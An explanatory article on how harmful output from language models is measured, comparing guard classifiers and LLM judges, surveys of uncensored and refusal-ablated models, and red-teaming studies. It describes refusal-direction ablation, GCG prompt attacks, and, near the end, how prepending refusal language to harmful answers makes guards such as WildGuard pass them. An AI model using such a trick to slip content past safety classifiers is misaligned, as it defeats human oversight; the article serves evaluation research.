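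Even an expert could not settle 39 of the 140 distinct answers (28%) in the audit for *Fool's Gold*, and the study excluded them. Among the rest, expert and judge agreed on 72%, with a kappa of 0.45. These remaining answers can stand in for all 140 only if the excluded ones resemble them. Without that assumption, the rate over all 140 could lie anywhere in a range 28 percentage points wide, and more labels from the same expert would not narrow it much.

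## Surveys of published studies and of released uncensored models

Correcting a guard's verdicts with human labels requires a written definition of harm for the labellers to apply. Few published studies write their own definition. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a model to see what harmful output it produces. Five develop a definition of harm, and 23 give none.

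In June 2025, the researchers searched the main venues for research on AI, language technology and human–computer interaction and found 433 papers. Two of them screened every abstract and kept 99 papers, then dropped 23 after reading the full texts, which left 76. Each coded half of these, and the two then checked all the codes together. The counts below overlap because many papers combine several methods.

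| What the papers do | Papers (of 76) |
|---|---|
| Report an attack success rate | 66 |
| Report a harm score | 21 |
| Report a refusal rate | 4 |
| Measure the usefulness or truth of the output | 3 |
| Use a classifier as judge | 39 (Llama Guard in 10) |
| Use a prompted language model as judge | 35 |
| Use a list of refusal phrases as judge | 14 |
| Use human annotation | 13 |
| Take a definition of harm from earlier work | 23 |
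| Give no definition of harm | 23 |
| Leave the definition to the judging model | 18 |
| Write their own definition of harm | 5 |

Most of these papers report how often an attack succeeded, but only three measure how useful the result was. One reports a faithfulness rate, one a truthfulness rate and one a helpfulness rate.

The counts apply only to this corpus, not to the whole field. The search required the words "red teaming" together with "framework", "taxonomy" or "guideline", so it may have missed preprints, industry reports and papers that use the term "jailbreaking" for the same work. Much of the research on uncensored models probably falls into these categories. Because each paper had a single coder before the joint check, Wan and colleagues can't estimate how often two independent coders would have agreed.

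### How a hazard list becomes a definition of harm

If a study measures harmful output by counting the answers that Llama Guard 3 labels unsafe, and never defines "harmful", its working definition of harm is Meta's hazard list. Meta's choice of categories, rather than any decision by the researchers, determines that general misinformation doesn't count and that tax advice might. With Llama Guard 2, which has eleven categories, the definition would be different even if the paper's wording stayed the same.

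Wan and colleagues found that 53 of the 76 papers reuse an existing list of risks, four propose a new one and 19 use none. The reused lists include the categories of Llama Guard 2, the usage policies of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and a 2023 US executive order on AI. Usage policies are companies' rules for what customers may do with their products, and a company may forbid harmless uses for legal or commercial reasons.

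The rules that turn a judge's output into a success rate are often very short. For Llama Guard 3, Wan and colleagues count a success "if its first output line is unsafe". In their own comparison of eight judges, they left out the hazard list from the guard's official template, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The guard then used whatever categories it had learned in training, so the prompt didn't define harm either.

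The definition of harm can also be unclear when the judge is a prompted language model. One judge prompt from the corpus mentions hate speech, discrimination and violence, then tells the model that "any part of the response containing harmful content is unsafe". This is circular, because the model still has to decide what harmful content is. Another prompt has the model rate an answer from 1 to 5 by "destructiveness or degree of harm" without showing it the request that produced the answer.

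A phrase list detects refusals by matching set phrases and does not assess harm. Subtracting its refusal rate from 100% gives at best a rough proxy for compliance, because a fully compliant answer could contain a listed phrase. The widely used list that Wan and colleagues reproduce has 37 phrases, including "never", "is not" and "Hello!".

Teams have a good reason to use a common guard model, because their results would not be comparable if each team wrote its own definition of harm. Benchmarks such as HarmBench fix a single evaluator for this reason. A paper that uses a common guard should still include the guard's definition, since a reader who sees "62% harmful" will otherwise assume it refers to harm in general rather than to the categories on Meta's list.

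### Twenty released models and two averages

Surveys of released models involve the same choices about prompts and judges. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for names, tags and descriptions suggesting that someone had removed a model's safeguards. The search terms ranged from "uncensored" to "unlock" and "roleplay". By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. Repositories from twenty accounts made up 85.8% of those downloads. Download counts don't measure the number of users, since one person may download the same file several times.

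Sokhansanj then tested 20 altered models and five original ones on 50 requests, which DeepSeek R1 had drafted and Sokhansanj had edited. Sokhansanj avoided the standard benchmarks because whoever altered the models might have trained them on those. A language model sorted the answers into categories ranging from gibberish through several kinds of refusal to partial and full compliance. The compliance rate includes both partial and full compliance.

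*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) exists in two versions with different results. In the September preprint, altered models complied with 74.1% of requests on average and original models with 18.8%. In the October journal article, the averages were 80.0% and 19.2%.

The most likely reason is that the judge changed. The preprint used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Sokhansanj checked its verdicts only by manual inspection. For the article, Sokhansanj labelled 300 randomly chosen answers and compared the verdicts of five candidate judges with those labels.

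| Candidate judge | Same verdict on compliance as Sokhansanj | Same category |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (journal article) | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97.3% | 85.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.3% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (preprint) | 89.0% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3% | 57.3% |

GPT-5 disagreed with Sokhansanj about whether an answer was compliant in one of 300 cases, and the preprint's judge disagreed in 33. If most of those 33 were compliant answers that the preprint's judge mistook for refusals, they could account for the whole 5.9-point rise. The preprint and the article list the same 25 models and sampling settings. Those settings leave some randomness in the output, so if Sokhansanj also generated new answers for the article, that may also have contributed to the rise.

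Percentage agreement can make a judge look better than it is. Compliance averaged 80.0% over 20 models and 19.2% over five, so about 68% of all the answers were compliant. A judge that called every answer compliant would therefore have agreed with Sokhansanj about 68% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B's agreement score was almost exactly the same, though it may have made quite different mistakes.

A different weakness of GPT-5's score is that Sokhansanj edited the requests and labelled the answers alone. An exact match of 99.3% on a six-category rubric is remarkably high, and a second labeller would have shown whether other people read the rubric the same way. The check also covers only compliance, and partial compliance includes answers that technically do what was asked but are too vague to be of much use. Based on the preprint's table of models, full compliance alone averages about 64% for the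 altered models and 16% for the originals, so partial compliance accounts for roughly ten points of the 74.1%.

Results for particular models and topics moved more than the averages did. The preprint ranks an altered GLM model 13th of 25, while the journal version names GLM among the families with the most compliant models. On requests about EU rules, altered DeepSeek models went from 90% to 80% even though the overall average rose. Such shifts are unsurprising with so few requests. A model that truly complies 80% of the time has a standard error of 5.7 points on 50 of them. (The preprint's percentages fit 49 scored requests, since no whole number out of 50 gives 73% or 41%.)

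The group averages also don't show how much any one model changed, because most of the 20 altered models don't descend from the five originals. The preprint does contain a few direct comparisons between an original and its altered version. Qwen 2.5 14B complied with 4% of requests before alteration and 67% after. For a DeepSeek model of similar size, compliance rose from 41% to 59%. The original DeepSeek model raises the average for the five originals, since the other four average 13%.

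Finally, the requests vary widely in severity. About half concern Chinese regulations, and one is for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Another is for a script in which an AI tutor guilt-trips students into buying premium features. Writing the poem counts as compliance, just as giving instructions for a violent crime does. The 80.0% therefore measures willingness to do things that some regulator might object to, not the share of answers that could hurt someone.

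### Uncensored models in cybercrime

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how criminals use uncensored models. To find these models, they gathered 17,104 candidates from Hugging Face and mapped which models were built from which others, and with what training data. A classifier used this map and the models' descriptions to label 11,598 of the candidates uncensored.

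The classifier's precision on models was 98.85% in cross-validation, but its reference labels came from tags, directories and developers' descriptions, so this mostly measures how well it reproduces what people claim about their models. To check how the models behave, Lin and colleagues tested 84 of those labelled uncensored and 22 labelled censored on 55 harmful requests, five from each of eleven categories.

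They used two measures. The response success rate is the share of answers that contain none of 227 refusal phrases. It averaged 69.3% for the uncensored models and 23.1% for the censored ones. For the harm score, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each rated answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's averages were 4.24 and 1.94, and Llama's were 4.18 and 1.76. (The percentages for the censored group fit 28 models better than the 22 that the paper states.)

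The two measures conflict in places. In the category of hate, insults and violence, 53.3% of the uncensored models' answers contained no refusal phrase, yet GPT-4o's average harm score was 4.47. Suppose that the average covers all answers and that every answer without a refusal phrase got the maximum score of 5. The remaining answers, which the phrase list counts as refusals, must then have averaged

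$$\frac{4.47 - 0.533\times 5}{0.467} \approx 3.9$$

On that reading, many of the supposed refusals contained material that GPT-4o rated as quite harmful, as would happen if a model gave a disclaimer and then fully complied. If the harm averages instead leave out refusals, the censored models' score of 1.94 would mean that most of their "successful" responses were nearly harmless, and a response success rate would measure different things in the two groups. On either reading, the phrase-based rate cannot be used as a measure of harm.

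Llama's harm scores are also doubtful, because they seem to reflect how fully an answer does something forbidden more than how badly anyone could get hurt. Llama gave the uncensored models' answers on tailored financial advice an average of 3.77, slightly above the 3.65 for physical harm. Refusals can't explain this, because the phrase list found more of them in financial advice. The requests come from a dataset built from model providers' usage policies, which forbid both kinds of help.

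Lin and colleagues chose these judges because earlier work had found that the GPT-4 and Llama 3 families agree well with human annotators. Sokhansanj's test is a reason to be careful with that evidence, because Llama 3.3 70B was the worst of the five candidates on the 300 labelled answers. Sokhansanj used a different task and prompt, so the result doesn't refute the harm scores, but it does show that a model family's reputation guarantees little. GPT-4o's similar averages are somewhat reassuring, but the two judges could still disagree on individual answers or share a bias.

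### A pilot on terrorist misuse

A 2026 benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism comes closer to measuring harmful consequences. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, the press release for the pilot, reports that about one in three responses across 27 models offered usable uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could have assembled from public sources. The organisation estimated uplift by running comparable web searches and grading how much a model's response added.

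In the pilot, testers graded almost 2,500 responses, roughly 90 per model, on 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse in the organisation's own list. Each request was a single question with no follow-up. The testers phrased requests with a stated wish to do harm, with no stated purpose, or as a researcher. Replacing the harmful purpose with research, without changing the technical content, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. A survey that phrases every request as research will therefore tend to find higher compliance in original models, and a smaller gap between them and uncensored models, than a survey that uses openly malicious requests.

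The organisation included two uncensored models among the 27 as a worst case. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but these rates measure only compliance and don't imply that nearly every answer would have helped an attacker. The one-in-three figure for uplift pools all 27 models.

Compliance and uplift may also overlap more in this pilot than their definitions suggest. Full refusals made up 57% of the responses. If a third of all responses gave uplift, and no full refusal did, then about three quarters of the other responses gave uplift. The models may have been that capable, or the graders may have tended to see uplift wherever they saw a detailed answer. Independent grading by specialists who didn't know which model had written each response would help distinguish these explanations.

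### Comparing the surveys

The large differences in compliance between altered and original models are credible. Altered models complied more often by 55 percentage points under the judge in Sokhansanj's preprint and by 61 under the judge in the article. Lin and colleagues used different requests, judged the answers with a phrase list, and found a gap of 46 points. The preprint's judge disagreed with Sokhansanj on 11% of the labelled answers, which is far too few errors to produce a 55-point gap.

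The surveys also show that thousands of these models are available, though the exact number depends on the definition. Lin and colleagues call a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them. Their four most downloaded entries are ordinary releases: two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, the Mistral 7B base model and GPT-Neo 1.3B. Together they have 52.6 million downloads, more than all of Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories combined. 10a Labs counted a total of 11,635 originals and copies, which is close to Lin and colleagues' 11,598 only by coincidence, because the two counts cover different periods and follow different rules.

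Levels of compliance are much harder to compare than gaps or counts.

| Survey | Altered or uncensored models | Requests | What decided compliance | Support for that judge | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj, preprint | 20 | 50 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Manual inspection | 74.1% |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, journal version | 20 | 50 | GPT-5 | 300 answers labelled by the author | 80.0% |
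| Lin and colleagues | 84 | 55 | Absence of 227 phrases | Phrases taken from real refusals | 69.3% |

None of the figures in the last column is a guard-unsafe rate, and model selection alone could explain the difference between them, so they don't show that Sokhansanj's models were more dangerous. Sokhansanj favoured large and recent models, while Lin and colleagues sampled at random from uncensored models made in each of four ways and added the models those descended from.

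The choice of requests could explain it too. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the uncensored models' response success rate was 89.0% for malware and 81.4% for political campaigning, but 52.6% for financial advice and 39.8% for adult content. With the same 84 models and phrase list, a survey limited to the first two topics would have reported 85%, and one limited to the other two 46%. To learn whether one set of released models is more compliant than another, researchers would have to give both the same requests and score every answer with the same judge. Even then, the ranking might depend on the judge.

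## Several judges on the same outputs

Running several judges on the same set of answers shows how much the judge alone matters, which surveys that also differ in their models and requests can't show. Wan and colleagues ran such an experiment alongside their review of 76 papers, and half of the answers in it come from uncensored models.

The study used all 520 requests from AdvBench, the list of harmful requests that the reviewed papers reuse most, and two Meta models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each model answered the whole list twice. In one round, the model was intact and a prompt attack called GCG added a computed string of text to each request. In the other, the model had undergone refusal-direction ablation and the requests were plain. Eight judges each scored all 2,080 answers.

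Four of the judges are a phrase list, Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier and OpenAI's moderation service, which receives only the answer. The other four are GPT-4o with grading prompts from published papers. One prompt is the 1–5 harm rating that omits the request, and another is the safe-or-unsafe question with the circular definition of harm. The third lists fourteen factors, from animal abuse to terrorism, and has GPT-4o give safety scores from 0 to 10. The last has GPT-4o judge whether the answer is an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour, under rules that exclude vague answers and coding answers without code.

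| Judge | Prompt attack, Llama 2 | Prompt attack, Llama 3 | Ablation, Llama 2 | Ablation, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 6.7% | 6.3% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 66.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 88.5% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 89.8% | 93.3% |
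| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | none | none |

Every judge ranks ablation far above the prompt attack. The gap ranges from 58.1 points with OpenAI Moderation to 91.0 points with the 0–10 judge, both on Llama 3. Most of that spread comes from the phrase list and OpenAI Moderation. Without them, every gap lies between 82 and 91 points.

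The phrase list probably gives low rates after ablation because compliant answers can contain the listed phrases. Converted to counts, the percentages show that Llama Guard 3 labelled 975 of the 1,040 ablated answers unsafe, while the phrase list counted 830 as free of refusals. So at least 145 answers contained a listed phrase and were still labelled unsafe.

Smaller differences are less reliable than the gap between the two attacks. After ablation, the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 judges unsafe is about five points higher for Llama 3 than for Llama 2, which is more than sampling error would explain with 520 answers per model. The HarmBench classifier finds a difference of two points, which chance could easily produce, and OpenAI Moderation finds almost none. A researcher who used only Llama Guard 3 might conclude that the newer model is less safe once its refusals are removed, but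 the other two judges' results would not support that conclusion.

Even a single judge's scores can give different success rates, depending on the cutoff for counting an answer as a success. On the prompt-attack answers, the 1–5 judge gives a rate of 4.6% if scores of 3 and above count, but 1.3% if only the maximum score counts, as in some published studies. The 0–10 judge's rate varies only from 5.6% to 6.2% across cutoffs, because its scores cluster at the two ends of the scale.

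Wan and colleagues tried a ninth judge, a classifier for toxic language, but left it out of the comparison. It flagged three of the 1,040 prompt-attack answers, none of which was among the 48 that the human annotator counted as successes. Most successful answers to AdvBench requests are harmful instructions written in ordinary, polite language.

No one labelled the ablated answers, so the rates in the two ablation columns can't be checked against human labels. Only one person labelled the prompt-attack answers. Llama Guard 3 ran without its hazard list, which could have changed its rates. Four of the eight judges are the same language model, so agreement among the eight is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

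### Testing whether error rates transfer

A researcher could use the human labels on the prompt-attack answers to estimate each judge's errors, then correct the ablation rates without labelling any ablated answers. Wan and colleagues don't attempt this, but the counts they publish are enough to test whether it would work. The calculation that follows is not in their paper.

OpenAI Moderation is the clearest case. It caught 13 of the 48 labelled successes, a sensitivity of 27%, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 41%. It also flagged 45 of the other 992 answers, or 4.5%. With those error rates it could never flag more than 27% of any set of answers, even if every one of them were harmful. It flagged 66% of the ablated answers. Putting the numbers into the Rogan–Gladen estimator gives

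$$\hat{p} = \frac{0.660-0.045}{0.271-0.045} \approx 2.72$$

which would mean that 272% of the ablated answers are harmful.

The same calculation for all eight judges, with the two models pooled, gives the following.

| Judge | Successes caught, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Ablated answers flagged | Rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 41 (85%) | 27 (2.7%) | 79.8% | 93% |
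| Llama Guard 3 | 45 (94%) | 20 (2.0%) | 93.8% | 100% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 (56%) | 6 (0.6%) | 89.7% | 160% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 (27%) | 45 (4.5%) | 66.0% | 272% |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 32 (67%) | 16 (1.6%) | 89.4% | 135% |
| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 38 (79%) | 12 (1.2%) | 91.5% | 116% |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 41 (85%) | 24 (2.4%) | 94.3% | 111% |
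| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 39 (81%) | 8 (0.8%) | 88.9% | 110% |

If the error rates had carried over, the eight values in the last column would be roughly equal, because all eight corrections estimate how the same person would judge the same answers. Instead, they range from 93% to 272%, and six are impossible because they exceed 100%.

Sensitivity was estimated from only 48 successes, so chance could explain the results between 110% and 116%, but it can't explain the three largest. OpenAI Moderation flagged 66% of the ablated answers, although the 95% interval for its sensitivity ends at 41%. The corresponding figures are 90% and 69% for the HarmBench classifier, and 89% and 78% for the 1–5 judge. Llama Guard 3's result of 100% is possible, but it doesn't show that the judge's errors stayed the same.

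The calculation shows that at least one of a judge's two error rates changed. It doesn't say which. In principle, OpenAI Moderation could have kept its low sensitivity and started flagging most harmless answers. Suppose its sensitivity was still 41%, the top of the interval, and it flagged every harmless answer. To reach 66% overall, the harmful share $p$ would have to satisfy

$$0.41\,p + (1-p) \ge 0.66$$

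so at most 58% of the ablated answers could be harmful. The other seven judges put the share between 80% and 94%. Unless they are all far too high, OpenAI Moderation's sensitivity must have risen. If the true share is 80%, its sensitivity on the ablated answers is at least 57%, about double the figure from the prompt attack. Its measured errors on one set of answers therefore can't correct its verdicts on the other, even though the requests and the underlying models are the same.

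### The mix of harms as a cause

One likely reason is that the two sets contain different kinds of harm. At least 23 of the 48 successes were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and these 23 were among the 35 successes it missed. Wan and colleagues ran GCG with less computing power than its inventors did, and an intact model under a weak attack still declines most dangerous requests. The requests it does answer probably tend to be milder. Ablation suppresses refusals of every kind, so the ablated answers should have roughly the same mix of harms as AdvBench itself. Wan and colleagues don't break the ablated answers down by type, so this remains a hypothesis.

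The published counts allow a rough test if we assume that the service never catches misinformation. It missed 23 misinformation answers and caught 13 of the other 25 successes, or 52%. The mix could therefore explain much of the rise from 27% to 66%. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because 52% is still below 66% and the ablated answers must include some misinformation, which would lower the rate. But an estimate from 25 answers could be off by 18 points either way. The ablated answers may also be longer or more explicit than those from the prompt attack, which would make them easier to flag.

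The HarmBench classifier has a similar weakness. It caught 17 of the 22 labelled successes on Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama 3, and 14 of its 16 misses on Llama 3 were answers to misinformation requests. False alarms also vary by model. OpenAI Moderation flagged 11 harmless answers from Llama 2 and 34 from Llama 3. Of those 34, 32 contain refusal phrases, and most decline a request about bombs or weapons. The service doesn't receive the request, so its input for a refusal to explain bomb-making is mainly text about bombs. Ablation removes most refusals, and so most opportunities for this error.

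These errors can reverse a ranking. The HarmBench classifier puts the prompt attack's success rate at 4.4% on Llama 2 and 1.9% on Llama 3, which makes Llama 3 look safer. OpenAI Moderation gives 3.5% and 7.7%, so Llama 3 looks more dangerous. The human labels show little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the HarmBench difference is no longer statistically significant, but the OpenAI difference is, even though it comes from flagged refusals.

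Llama Guard 3 missed only three of the 48 successes, so it must have flagged at least 20 of the 23 misinformation answers that OpenAI Moderation missed, even though Meta's hazard list doesn't cover misinformation in general. This may be because the prompt left out the list, or because the guard applies its categories more loosely than Meta's definitions suggest. Either way, a guard's published hazard list doesn't reliably predict what it will flag.

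### A panel of seven judges

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) from the consulting firm PwC made a much larger comparison. To get training labels for small, fast safety classifiers, they collected 563,216 answers from 16 models and had seven judges vote on each answer. The models were ordinary ones, not uncensored ones, and were accessed through their providers' interfaces under several kinds of prompt attack.

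Agreement was low. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters by averaging over pairs, was 0.232. Some pairs did much better than others:

| Pair of judges | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench and AILuminate (both prompted language models) | 0.668 |
| StrongREJECT and Llama Guard 3 | 0.115 |
| StrongREJECT and Llama Guard 4 | 0.102 |
| StrongREJECT and a Claude model with a safety prompt | 0.033 |

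StrongREJECT is a published rubric that scores an answer on a continuous scale. Jeon and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to a systematic difference between judges of compliance, such as StrongREJECT, and classifiers built on a hazard list, such as Llama Guard. That explanation fits the two values near 0.1. It is harder to apply to the last row of the table, because StrongREJECT and the Claude judge both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The same model, given different instructions, produced two sets of verdicts that agreed barely more than expected by chance. Readers therefore learn little about what a judge measures from the name of its model unless the study also gives the grading prompt.

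The judges also flagged different shares of a separate set of 42,899 answers from four frontier models: Llama Guard 4 flagged 3.5%, Llama Guard 3 9.1%, and the Claude judge and StrongREJECT 25.1% each. Jeon and colleagues describe Llama Guard 4 as flagging too little and the two at 25.1% as flagging too much, but they base this on reference labels for the prompts. Nobody labelled the answers, so the comparison can't show which rate is closest to the true share of harmful answers.

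### How dropping disputed answers raises kappa

*Do Encoders Suffice?* also reports a kappa of 0.805 for the same panel, which suggests strong agreement, but only on answers that no judge called harmful or that at least five of the seven did. Jeon and colleagues dropped every answer with one to four harmful votes, 45.4% of the total, which left about 307,000.

The filter has a sensible purpose, since a classifier may learn better from clear examples. But the higher kappa says almost nothing about the judges, because the filter selects answers by how far the judges agree. Imagine seven judges who never read the answers and each label a random 20% of them harmful. Over all the answers their kappa is 0. Now apply the same filter. About 21% of the answers have no harmful votes at all and stay in, along with the roughly 0.5% that happen to have five or more. On what remains, the average pair of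 judges agrees 99.0% of the time and chance agreement is 96.9%, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.990-0.969}{1-0.969} \approx 0.68$$

Seven judges with no information about the answers would look fairly reliable. The value of 0.232 shows that the real judges' verdicts do share information, but 0.805 mostly reflects the filter.

The filter is also lopsided, because it drops an answer that six judges call safe and one calls harmful but keeps an answer that five call harmful and two call safe. The dropped answers probably include many of the cases that matter most for uncensored models, such as answers that comply with a request but are too vague to use. A judge of compliance and a judge of harmful content could reasonably label such an answer differently.

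Jeon and colleagues found that their smaller classifier's F1 score rose from 0.547 on the full test set to 0.800 on a filtered one, and they suggest that noisy labels had lowered the first score. That may be right, but the filtered answers are also easier to classify, which would raise the score even if the original labels were correct.

### Agreement depends on the subject

Judges agree more on some subjects than on others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models whether the same answers from GPT-4o mini were safe. For 56 requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects, the judges' agreement on the English answers was 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. For 300 requests for regulated advice, such as financial advice, or for an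 automated decision about a person, it was −0.04, slightly worse than chance.

Raw agreement on that second group was still 74%, because most judges called most of the answers safe. When one label is this common, a value of −0.04 is compatible with frequent agreement. Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. Meta's hazard list is similarly strict about specialised advice, but the other five judges evidently aren't.

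The agreement of 0.60 on violent subjects may overstate how well judges would agree on answers from uncensored models. GPT-4o mini mostly answered those requests with refusals or standard disclaimers, and judges recognise refusals easily, with agreement of 0.90 on whether an answer was a refusal. The prompt-attack answers in the experiment by Wan and colleagues show the same pattern. All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers and all eight accepted 10. They split on the remaining 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes. An uncensored model produces few refusals, so most of its answers require a harder judgment.

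### Whether a panel helps

No single judge is reliable, so a natural remedy is to use several and either check that a conclusion holds under each judge or take a majority vote.

Checking a conclusion under several judges has worked reasonably well. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist attacks spread over a whole conversation. GPT-5 mini judged 93.4% of the replies from their best version of Qwen3 8B safe, compared with 85.7% for the best rival method. One variant of their training used the HarmBench classifier as its reward, so the evaluation needed a judge that had played no part in training. They report that their method's lead in safety holds under six judges, including Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard.

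Those six judges correlated only moderately on individual replies. Both findings can be true because the comparison averages over 3,738 conversations, so the judges' disagreements mostly cancel if none of them favours one method's style. In Wan and colleagues' ablation results on uncensored models, the effect likewise had the same direction under every judge, but its size varied by up to 33 points.

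Errors that cancel in an average over many models can still distort comparisons between individual models. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) measured how often models still refused after being edited to remove refusals (informally called abliteration), once with WildGuard and once with a keyword count over the opening of each answer. The two methods matched when averaged over all the models, but differed by a mean of seven points on individual models. If one model's rate is seven points too high and another's is seven too low, a comparison between them is off by 14. Young also acknowledges that WildGuard hasn't been validated against human labels on edited models, so where the two methods differ, neither can be assumed correct.

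A different remedy is a majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The gain can disappear when some judges are less accurate than others. If one judge is right 88% of the time and the other two 70%, the majority is right 86% of the time, slightly less often than the best judge alone. A vote also can't correct errors that most of the judges share. The HarmBench classifier and OpenAI Moderation each missed many misinformation answers that Llama Guard 3 caught, and in a panel of those three they would outvote it whenever both missed the same answer.

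*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence. It tests how readily models help people gain power or take it from others, and uses one language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to decide whether each answer is a refusal. On 60 answers that people had labelled without seeing DeepSeek's verdicts, DeepSeek matched the majority human label 88% of the time (kappa 0.77). It did as well as the best of five other judges and better than majority panels made up of those five.

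The result is a reason not to assume that votes help, but it supports little beyond that. With 60 answers, the 95% interval around 88% runs from about 78% to 94%, so the test could have missed a modest advantage for the panels. Martorell and colleagues also asked only about refusal, in ordinary models. Judges already agree fairly well on refusal, so a panel has less to add there than it might on harm.

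StrongREJECT and Llama Guard 4 may disagree about harm because they measure different things. Better voting wouldn't solve this, since the combined verdict would measure neither. The result also depends on which judges are on the panel. Jeon and colleagues used two versions of Llama Guard and five prompted language models. Replacing three of the language models with guards would move the majority towards Meta's hazard list, even if the answers being judged stayed the same. Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that adding judges doesn't guarantee reliability and can add variability. Selecting judges because they agree with each other, which they mention as an option, has the same weakness as selecting answers on which judges agree.

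Wan and colleagues more modestly recommend reporting results under more than one judge when comparing attacks or models. Unlike a vote, this keeps the disagreement visible. For the ablated Llama models, the pooled rates are 66% under OpenAI Moderation, 80% under the phrase list, 90% under the HarmBench classifier and 94% under Llama Guard 3. Someone who sees all four can tell that most refusals are gone and that the share of harmful answers is uncertain by almost 30 points.

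## Experiments that alter the response and keep the harmful content

Comparing judges on the same answers shows how often they disagree, but rarely why. To look for causes, researchers can take answers that one judge labels unsafe, change something that doesn't affect the harm, and run the same judge again. If the labels change more often than they do when the judge is rerun on the unchanged answers, the alteration is the cause.

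In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) used refusal language to alter responses while keeping the harmful content. They suspected that guards learn to treat a refusal as proof of safety because of how developers build the training data.

### How guards learn what a safe answer looks like

Developers train a guard model on pairs of requests and answers, each with a label. For harmful requests, they need both safe and harmful answers. They often get the safe ones from a model with safety training, which refuses most harmful requests, and the harmful ones from a model without such training. As a result, most of the safe answers are refusals, and hardly any of the harmful answers contain a refusal.

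Feng and colleagues counted the answers to harmful requests in two training sets for guard models. Han and colleagues used the first, WildGuardMix, to train WildGuard. The second, GR-Train, is the training set for GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict.

| Answer and its label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
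| Compliance, unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| **Total** | **21,286** | **43,074** |

A guard that learned only to detect refusals and labeled every other answer harmful would match 89% of these WildGuardMix labels and 93% of the GR-Train labels. Its "harmful" verdicts would mostly measure compliance.

Aegis2, a later version of NVIDIA's Aegis dataset, adds 5,200 safe answers that a language model wrote. Many of them explain the danger, offer other help or redirect the conversation, so a guard trained on Aegis2 has more examples of safe answers that don't read like stock refusals.

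### Adding refusal language to harmful answers

For their main test, Feng and colleagues used the 282 harmful answers in WildGuard's test set. They made three versions of each answer, each with a different short refusal added and every original word kept. As a control, they added one of three neutral sentences instead. They counted a failure when a guard flagged the original answer but passed at least one of its three altered versions.

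| Guard | Harmful answers flagged before any change | Failures with refusal language | Failures with neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
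| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B (Aegis2) | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B (Aegis2) | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The failure rates are percentages of all the harmful answers, including those the guard missed from the start. WildGuard originally caught 67.4% of the answers, so refusal language made it miss more than half of those it had caught.

Counting an answer if any of three refusals changes the verdict could overstate the effect of a single sentence. It doesn't for WildGuard, because the most effective refusal alone gives the full rate of 37.7%. For GuardReasoner 8B, the most effective refusal alone gives a rate of 11.7%.

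WildGuard seems to respond to refusals rather than to particular words. A fragment of one refusal caused failures on 4.6% of the answers, and the complete sentence caused failures on 21.4%. A fragment that expressed no refusal caused none.

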